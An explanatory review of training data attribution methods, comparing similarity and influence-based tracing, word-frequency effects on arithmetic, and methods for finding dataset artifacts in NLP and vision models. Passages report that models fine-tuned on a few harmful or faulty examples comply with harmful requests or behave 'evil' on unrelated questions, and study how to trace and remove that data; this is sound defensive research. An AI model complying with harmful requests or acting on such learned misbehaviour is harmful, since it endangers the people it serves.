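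Gradient and embedding methods agreed little on any measure. Their rank correlation was negligible, and the only pairings of different types to exceed 65% on the pairwise test were word overlap with embeddings. Schoenegger and Roth recommend a substitute of the same type for anyone who needs to use less compute, for example to narrow down candidates before running a more demanding method.

### Same kind, or actual cause?

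Even if similarity and gradients give such different results, similarity might be the better guide, and the harmful-data experiment by Li and colleagues seems to support this. They mixed 20 harmful examples into 230 harmless ones, fine-tuned the model on the mixture, and prompted it for harmful answers. They then checked whether the top-ranked training example for each answer was harmful. On Llama2-7b, it was harmful 97.7% of the time when ranked by similarity between final-layer representations, and 7.3% of the time with DataInf, the best of the influence methods.

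Picking at random would succeed 8% of the time, but GD and LiSSA scored 0.1% and 0.3%. A method can do that much worse than chance only by systematically favouring harmless examples. Long gradients could cause this, and the comparison is uneven because it left out gradient cosine, which normalizes for gradient length and had done well on BERT.

Similarity was also less thorough than you would expect from its headline number. Its top 20 contained 51.3% of the harmful examples on Llama and only 16.1% on Mistral, where chance would give 8%. A single good match may be enough to explain one answer, but it isn't enough to clean the dataset.

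A more basic objection is that a method scores well in the experiment if it returns an example of the same kind as the model's answer, even if that example didn't cause the answer. Pezeshkpour and colleagues conceded this in a footnote in 2021. The paper does have better evidence of causation than usual. Llama complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data and with 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmless and harmful data, so the harmful examples as a group clearly caused the behaviour. But we still don't know which of them caused a particular answer.

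Li and colleagues reply in part by retraining. On three other datasets, they collected the top-ranked examples for every validation input and fine-tuned new models on only those. The examples chosen by similarity produced better models on emotion labelling and rule-based sentence changes, and all methods tied on simple arithmetic problems. This shows that the selected examples are useful for training, but a selection can be useful because it is varied and covers every class. If GD keeps returning the same few outliers, its selection will be small and narrow, and models trained on it will perform worse for that reason. They did not run this test on the harmful data.

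They also suggest that influence functions are fundamentally flawed because they track changes in parameters rather than in behaviour. Their evidence is that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama's parameters by the same distance, 0.13. But the influence function multiplies the parameter shift by the test gradient, so it depends on the direction of the shift as well as its length, and two shifts of equal length can have opposite effects.

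A better test of cause is whether a score predicts what retraining does. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 100 random subsets of each of four datasets. The resulting linear datamodeling scores, multiplied by 100, were:

| Method | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
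|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer similarity | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1.89 | 11.94 | 3.86 |
| General text embeddings (GTE-Small) | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.14 | 26.80 | 7.65 |
| TracIn | 14.75 | 9.21 | 10.75 | 10.60 | 11.33 |
| LoGra (normalized, with Hessian) | 19.75 | 12.38 | 14.88 | 26.82 | 18.45 |
| AirRep | 21.11 | 22.58 | 15.14 | 46.08 | 26.23 |

Ordinary similarity predicts almost nothing on three of the four datasets. The exception is SafeRLHF, whose responses are labelled safe or unsafe. There, general text embeddings tie with the best gradient method, which fits the harmful-data experiment. When one broad property such as harmfulness drives the outcome, finding examples with that property comes close to finding the cause. On FLAN, a mixture of 66 language tasks, finding similar examples does not come close. This pattern rests on one safety dataset, so it is suggestive at best, but it would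 explain why similarity looks excellent in some papers and useless in others.

AirRep, the paper's own method, is a similarity method that learns from retraining. The researchers fine-tuned the small model on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded the losses. They then trained a 30-million-parameter text encoder so that its similarity scores would rank the subsets by those losses. AirRep beats LoGra on every dataset, runs about 80 times faster, and still performs well for target models of up to 7 billion parameters.

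Some of that lead comes from how AirRep combines the examples in a group, giving more weight to the relevant ones. Without this step it averages 19.82, only slightly ahead of LoGra's 18.45, and that is probably the fairer comparison for tracing a prediction to single examples. AirRep also takes compute to train. If it has to be trained anew, it becomes more efficient overall than a small version of LoGra only after scoring about 475,000 examples. The authors tested it on fine-tuning, not pretraining.

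At the scale of pretraining, developers may openly settle for similarity. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model that Guide Labs designed to be interpretable. For any passage it writes, the system searches about 11 billion chunks of training text for the nearest matches. Madsen and colleagues consider influence functions intractable at this size and call their retrieval "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". They report that the search index returns a chunk's own entry among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. Like the near-copy test on BERT, this shows that the search works, but not whether the retrieved text shaped the output.

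### Counting words in the pretraining data

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan, Singh and colleagues counted how often numbers occur in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of text, rather than scoring individual documents. They compared the counts with the accuracy of three models trained on the Pile: GPT-Neo with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J with 6 billion.

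The tasks were simple sums, products and conversions of time units. The researchers measured accuracy for each number across many questions containing it, then calculated how much higher average accuracy was for the most frequent tenth of the numbers than for the least frequent tenth. On multiplication with two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J averaged 35.9%, and this gap was 77.6 percentage points. On addition it averaged 88.2%, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the least frequent numbers appeared millions of times. GPT-J's accuracy differed by more than 20 points between products of 24 and products of 23.

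Razeghi and colleagues say that they do not claim frequency causes the accuracy and that confounders may remain. One possible confounder is that small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply. Their results show that the difficulty of a task matters. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and the gap on that task vanished once the prompt contained eight examples. Establishing cause would require changing how often a number appears in the corpus and training again. The finding also comes from the GPT-style models of its time, and a gap in GPT-J's multiplication does not show what models can do in late 2026.

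Public discussion made stronger claims than the paper did. Murray's UC Irvine news item, *Machine Learning 'Street Talk' Podcast Features Reality Check*, covers a podcast on which Singh and Razeghi appeared. It quotes the co-host Keith Duggar as saying that the work "proves it's not doing reasoning". Razeghi says more mildly that performance is "pretty sensitive to statistics from the pre-training data", and that this raises concerns about how robust the models' reasoning is. The item does not quote Singh.

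## Finding misleading patterns in datasets

Some properties of training data matter because they recur across thousands of examples. One is how often a number appears, which matters for GPT-J's arithmetic. In a labelled dataset, a recurring property can let a model guess the label without doing the task.

### What counts as an artifact

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour and colleagues define a dataset artifact as a feature of the text that correlates with the label in the distribution that produced the training data, but not in the ideal distribution for the task. Training data is often produced through crowd workers or automatic collection. Sampling from the ideal distribution would be too expensive, but one can imagine expert annotators labelling texts drawn carefully from the population on which the model will be used.

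*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) gives an example from SNLI, another dataset for natural language inference. In its training set, 2,368 examples containing the word "nobody" have the label "contradiction" and only 13 have another label. Yet the presence of "nobody" in a pair of sentences should not reveal whether they contradict each other.

An artifact can be granular, like the single word "nobody", or abstract, like lexical overlap between a premise and a hypothesis, which is a pattern across the input rather than any one word.

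The definition covers only the data, not whether a model uses the artifact in general or in a particular prediction. Serrano and colleagues reweighted the training examples to weaken the associations between thousands of words and the labels, then trained new models on the reweighted data. The new models were somewhat less biased, but they still did better on examples that had the usual label for their words. The reweighting had strengthened associations between two-word phrases and labels, so models can still learn the bias from a dataset that has improved on a word-by-word check.

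Models can also ignore an artifact. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) identified ten surface patterns that correlate with labels in MNLI, then edited them out of test pairs while trying to keep the meaning. It confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the patterns, but confirmed only six for RoBERTa, which was trained on the same data.

### Testing the data without a model

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, a paper that Singh co-wrote, propose a stricter definition. In a task that requires understanding language, they argue, no single word should give any information about the label, so every correlation between a word and a label is spurious. This leads to a test that needs only the dataset. For a word that occurs n times, let p̂ be the share of those occurrences with a given label, and let p₀ be the share expected if the word were uninformative (one third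 in SNLI, which has three labels). Then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Suppose there are two labels, so that p₀ is 0.5. A word that appears in 100 examples, 60 of them positive, has a z of 2, while a word that appears in 10,000 examples, 5,300 of them positive, has a z of 6 despite its weaker correlation. The older measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), would rank the first word higher because it compares p̂ with the label's overall frequency and does not depend on n.

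On SNLI, the test picks out ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near". To see whether these words affect a model's predictions, Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and gave it one word at a time as input. For each label, the average predicted probability of that label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z than for the 50 with the lowest. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

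Collecting more data the same way makes a misleading pattern easier to detect but does not remove it. Gardner and colleagues model human bias by assuming that when a word appears with the "wrong" label, the annotator rejects the example with probability r and draws another. As the dataset grows, the share of examples containing the word that have the favoured label settles at 1/(2 − r), which is 0.67 when r is 0.5.

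Under this definition, "amazing" is an artifact in film reviews, but under the definition in the 2022 paper it is not, because an ideal sample of reviewers would also use the word mostly as praise. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, explains why the difference matters. If reviewers tend to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in the sentence "the pizza was amazing" correlate with a positive label. Changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Only the correlation with "pizza" is likely to mislead a model on other data, and the counts alone don't show which of the two correlations is misleading.

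Eisenstein's distinction seems more useful for cleaning a dataset. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) makes the related point that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in place, while too much discards meaningful signal. The definition based on two distributions avoids treating "amazing" as a fault, but someone has to decide what the ideal distribution looks like.

### Highlighting words inside training examples

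Testing a dataset cannot show what a model uses, and testing only single words also misses abstract artifacts. Attribution methods start from the model instead, but neither kind of attribution is enough on its own, as the example of "yo! that's sick" and "shut up!" showed.

That example is fairly easy, because the exclamation mark appears in the test input, where feature attribution can find it. The two sentences in a HANS pair share their words, so highlighting some of those words does not show that the overlap itself mattered.

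Training-feature attribution (TFA) applies feature attribution to the influence score instead of the prediction. The score I(t, i) measures how much training example i counts towards the prediction for test example t. BERT turns each word of the training example into a vector, and TFA takes the gradient of I(t, i) with respect to that vector. A large gradient means that a small change to the vector would greatly change the score.

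Pezeshkpour and colleagues then average the entries of each word's gradient to get one number per word. They chose the average because it had worked well in earlier research and keeps the sign, which separates words that add to the score from words that reduce it. The average is a rough measure, since it gives the effect of raising every entry of the word's vector equally, which corresponds to no particular change in meaning.

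Singh and co-authors combine two instance attribution scores, RIF and Euclidean similarity (EUC), with two word scores, the plain gradient (G) and integrated gradients (IG). Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. RIF+G, for example, finds training examples with RIF and highlights their words with the plain gradient.

For abstract artifacts, a person looks at heatmaps of the most and least influential training examples and tries to spot a pattern. For granular artifacts, the method takes the top word from each of these examples and finds the words that recur. A third variant, LR, works without word gradients. It fits a logistic regression to distinguish the most influential examples from the least influential by the words they contain, and treats the words with the largest weights as candidate artifacts.

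The full procedure has four steps. The user chooses validation examples, either an ordinary split or a set of deliberately difficult cases, and runs the attribution methods on them. The user then counts words or inspects heatmaps to find candidate artifacts, and finally edits the validation examples to see whether the model's predictions change. The last step matters most because it tests the model directly and doesn't depend on the attribution scores being right.

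### Film ratings and shared words

Singh and his co-authors first looked for two artifacts that other researchers had reported. One is the ratings, such as "8/10", that appear in some of the film reviews in the IMDB dataset. It is debatable whether these fit the definition of an artifact, since people who write "8/10" usually did like the film, and that would be true in an ideal sample too. Singh and his co-authors count them as an artifact because they take the task to be judging sentiment from prose that does not state the answer.

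Singh and his co-authors trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that all contained a rating. Removing the rating changed 9% of the predictions. Replacing it with 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones changed 38%, so the model was clearly using the rating. They then measured how often a method's top five words included a number from 1 to 10.

For HANS, they largely kept the set-up of their 2021 overlap test and measured how often the top highlighted word in the training example appears in both its premise and its hypothesis.

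| Method | IMDB: rating in top five words (%) | HANS: top word is shared (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| PMI | 20.0 | – |
| Competency test | 0.0 | – |
| G | 64.0 | – |
| IG | 78.0 | – |
| RIF | 0.0 | 32.0 |
| EUC+G | 84.0 | 71.6 |
| RIF+G | 98.0 | 37.9 |
| EUC+IG | 53.0 | 80.9 |
| RIF+IG | 78.0 | 39.5 |
| EUC+LR | 99.0 | – |
| RIF+LR | 48.0 | – |

On IMDB, the best TFA variants found the rating almost every time, but the gain from looking at training reviews instead of the test review depended on which methods were combined. With plain gradients, the detection rate rose from 64% to 84% or 98%. With integrated gradients, it stayed at 78% with RIF and fell to 53% with EUC, so someone facing an unknown artifact would not know which variant to trust.

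The low figures for PMI and the competency test do not mean much, because each method produces a single list for the whole dataset. PMI's 20% means that one of its five words was a number, and the competency test did put ratings in its top ten. The authors point out that the comparison favours TFA, because its test reviews were chosen for containing ratings.

On HANS, RIF without highlights gives every word in the retrieved examples equal weight. Adding highlights raised the rate by only 6 to 8 points. The rates for EUC with highlights are far higher, but the table has no row for EUC alone, so it is unclear how much the highlights contributed. The authors consider EUC's advantage consistent with their 2021 comparison. But in that comparison, RIF and EUC retrieved examples with almost the same lexical overlap (0.55 and 0.56), so retrieval alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

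For their remaining experiments, they kept integrated gradients and RIF+G. The latter was the weakest TFA variant on HANS.

### Tweets and yes-or-no questions

The authors next looked for artifacts that nobody had reported. They first searched a dataset of 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. Earlier work had found that classifiers gave higher toxicity scores to tweets in African American Vernacular English, and the authors wanted to know why.

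Singh and his co-authors read the most influential training tweets and noticed nothing unusual. They then counted the top words across the misclassified tweets, leaving out words from a list of hate-speech terms. Feature attribution produced the full stop, "you", "@", "the", the colon and "&". TFA produced "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is".

To verify TFA's six candidates, they masked each one in tweets that contained it. Masking "white" changed 33.3% of the predictions, "you" 13.6%, "is" 12.5%, "@" 10.5%, "!" 7.6% and "trash" 5.0%, compared with 1.8% for a random word. The model uses these words and symbols, but feature attribution was about as good at finding such candidates. Masking the six it found changed 11.2% of predictions on average, compared with 13.8% for TFA's six, and TFA's average falls to 9.8% without "white".

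"White" may not be an artifact. It appears on the list beside "trash", and "white trash" is an insult, so masking "white" may remove a legitimate sign of toxicity. The masking test also doesn't explain the racial bias that prompted the search, because it doesn't show that these words account for the higher scores of tweets in African American Vernacular English.

The second search used BoolQ, in which a model answers a yes-or-no question about a passage. For the test question "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential training example was "Is thai basil the same as sweet basil?". The authors noticed that influential examples often shared the test question's structure. For half of the test questions containing "same", that word had one of the ten largest LR weights.

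They then reworded every test question of the form "Is X the same as Y?". Changing it to "Is X and Y the same?" keeps the meaning, so no answers should change, but 10% did. Changing it to "Is X different from Y?" reverses the meaning, so every answer should change, but only 23% did. The second result is more damaging because it suggests that the model largely ignored the difference between "same" and "different".

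The authors concede in a footnote that this case does not quite fit their definition of a dataset artifact, because the question structure does not correlate with either answer in the training data. It is better described as a failure of understanding.

The paper's summary of its case studies lists five artifacts, counting punctuation and specific words in tweets separately. It marks feature attribution as suitable for three, instance attribution for the other two, and TFA for all five. So for each artifact, one of the existing methods would have worked, but a user would have had to know which one to try.

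### Nine students and planted words

Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted artifacts in the IMDB reviews to test whether people can use these methods. In one version, they inserted one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "bizarre", into positive training reviews. The other versions used common first names and gendered pronouns. The planted words predicted the label in the training set but not in the test set.

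Nine graduate students from the authors' institutions each completed three tasks, with a different method and a different type of artifact each time. In each task, a student saw explanations for ten misclassified reviews, could try other inputs on the model, and then named the likely artifacts and their labels.

| Average per student | RIF | IG | RIF+G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts identified (%) | 3.7 | 31.6 | 47.0 |
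| Correct label given (%) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.5 |
| Inputs tried | 6.4 | 22.1 | 28.6 |
| Minutes | 8.0 | 8.2 | 10.1 |

The result for RIF is convincing even with so few people. Nine students would average 3.7% if one found a third of the planted words and the rest found none. The authors report that most students gave up early when they had only whole training reviews to read.

The advantage of RIF+G over integrated gradients is much less certain. The gap is 15 points, and with nine students per method, a single student finding all the artifacts instead of none would move an average by 11. The students also spent about two more minutes with RIF+G and tried more inputs, so some of the gain may come from effort. The study did not include a group that could query the model but saw no explanations.

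The task was also easier than a real search, because the authors had told the students that the artifacts were specific words whose presence or absence correlated with a label. In practice, a user may not know whether an artifact exists, let alone what kind it is.

### Must the validation data already show the problem?

TFA explains predictions on validation examples, so some of those examples must be affected by the artifact. If the validation examples come from the same flawed source as the training data, the artifact will mostly lead the model to the right answer, leaving few mistakes to investigate. The authors call this dependence on a good validation set their biggest caveat. For IMDB they chose reviews with ratings, and the designers of HANS built it because they already suspected that models relied on lexical overlap.

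A larger study of images supports the objection. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on planted signals such as a hospital tag or a blurred background. They asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who did not know about the planted signals failed to reject the faulty models conclusively, whichever explanation they saw. Those who saw influential training images gave both the faulty model and a sound one a median rating of 3. Even participants who knew about the signals rejected the faulty model only when they used a method that tests for a concept named in advance. For influence rankings, Adebayo and colleagues advise using a test input that contains the suspected signal. They did not test TFA, which might have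 helped by marking the signal inside the training images.

The experiments on tweets and BoolQ partly answer this objection, because the authors used ordinary test sets and still found something new. But they searched the tweets for the cause of a known bias, and they noticed the question structure in BoolQ by reading examples themselves.

Bacha and George (2025) give a stronger reply in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, which extends TFA from words to pixels. They added a red square to the training images of sheep in a sheep-or-cow task and left the test images unmarked. The model came to rely on the square and often classified unmarked sheep as cows. Grad-CAM, a feature attribution method for images, highlighted the sheep in one such test image, since there was no square. TFA highlighted the square in the most influential training image.

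So the validation data doesn't need to contain the artifact, as long as the model makes mistakes when the artifact is missing. But a person shown those training images would probably have noticed a bright red square even without a heatmap, so a subtler signal would test the highlighting better.

Bacha and George also tested whether the highlighted pixels matter. For 1,000 pairs of training and test images, they kept only some of the training image's pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and took one training step on the altered image. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 when they kept the top 20% of pixels and rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. The difference was no longer statistically clear at 70% of the pixels, as expected, since the two selections then largely overlap. One training step is a much weaker test than retraining, but the 2022 experiments on text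 did not measure how highlighted words affect training.

Searching the training data first also avoids the objection. Ravuru and Srivastava gave a language model unlabelled training examples and asked it to propose surface patterns as short pieces of code. Their system ran the code on the dataset, kept the patterns that correlated with a label in two separate parts of the data, and tested those patterns by editing them out of examples. It rediscovered lexical overlap and the link between negation and contradiction in MNLI without a special test set.

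The system confirmed no artifacts in the sentiment data, which Ravuru and Srivastava consider correct. But it may have missed one, because the data included IMDB, and BERT had relied on the ratings in IMDB reviews in 2022 experiments. Their approach can find only patterns that the language model proposes. TFA doesn't need proposed patterns, but it does need mistakes to explain, so the two methods could complement each other.

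### Highlights and concepts in language models

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method for examining individual tokens (words or parts of words) within a large language model's training examples. For a given output, the method updates the model in two opposite directions and measures how much the probability of each training token differs between the two updated models. In one example, the method highlights the phrase "centered on the city of Rome", and in another, it highlights first-person narration. The examples are plausible, but they don't establish that the highlighted tokens caused the output.

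Highlighted tokens are of limited use for patterns as broad as flattery or bad advice. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that tracing a single output tends to return training examples that merely share its wording. They replace the test example's loss in the influence function with the strength of a concept inside the model, measured, for example, along a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to "evil" behaviour.

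Kowal and colleagues tested their method on four datasets in which half of the examples contained a fault, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. Fine-tuning on such data can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Removing the examples their method scored highest and retraining reduced the "evil" behaviour of Qwen2.5-7B more than using ordinary influence functions did. A simpler version, which only measures how strongly each training example activates the concept, took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples instead of 1,161 and often worked nearly as well as influence functions.

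This handles abstract patterns better than highlighted words do, but the user has to choose the concept first, which brings back the problem of the unknown artifact. Kowal and colleagues also group training examples by features that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, finds in the model's activity. Nobody has to name those features beforehand, so the groups might reveal a pattern nobody had suspected.
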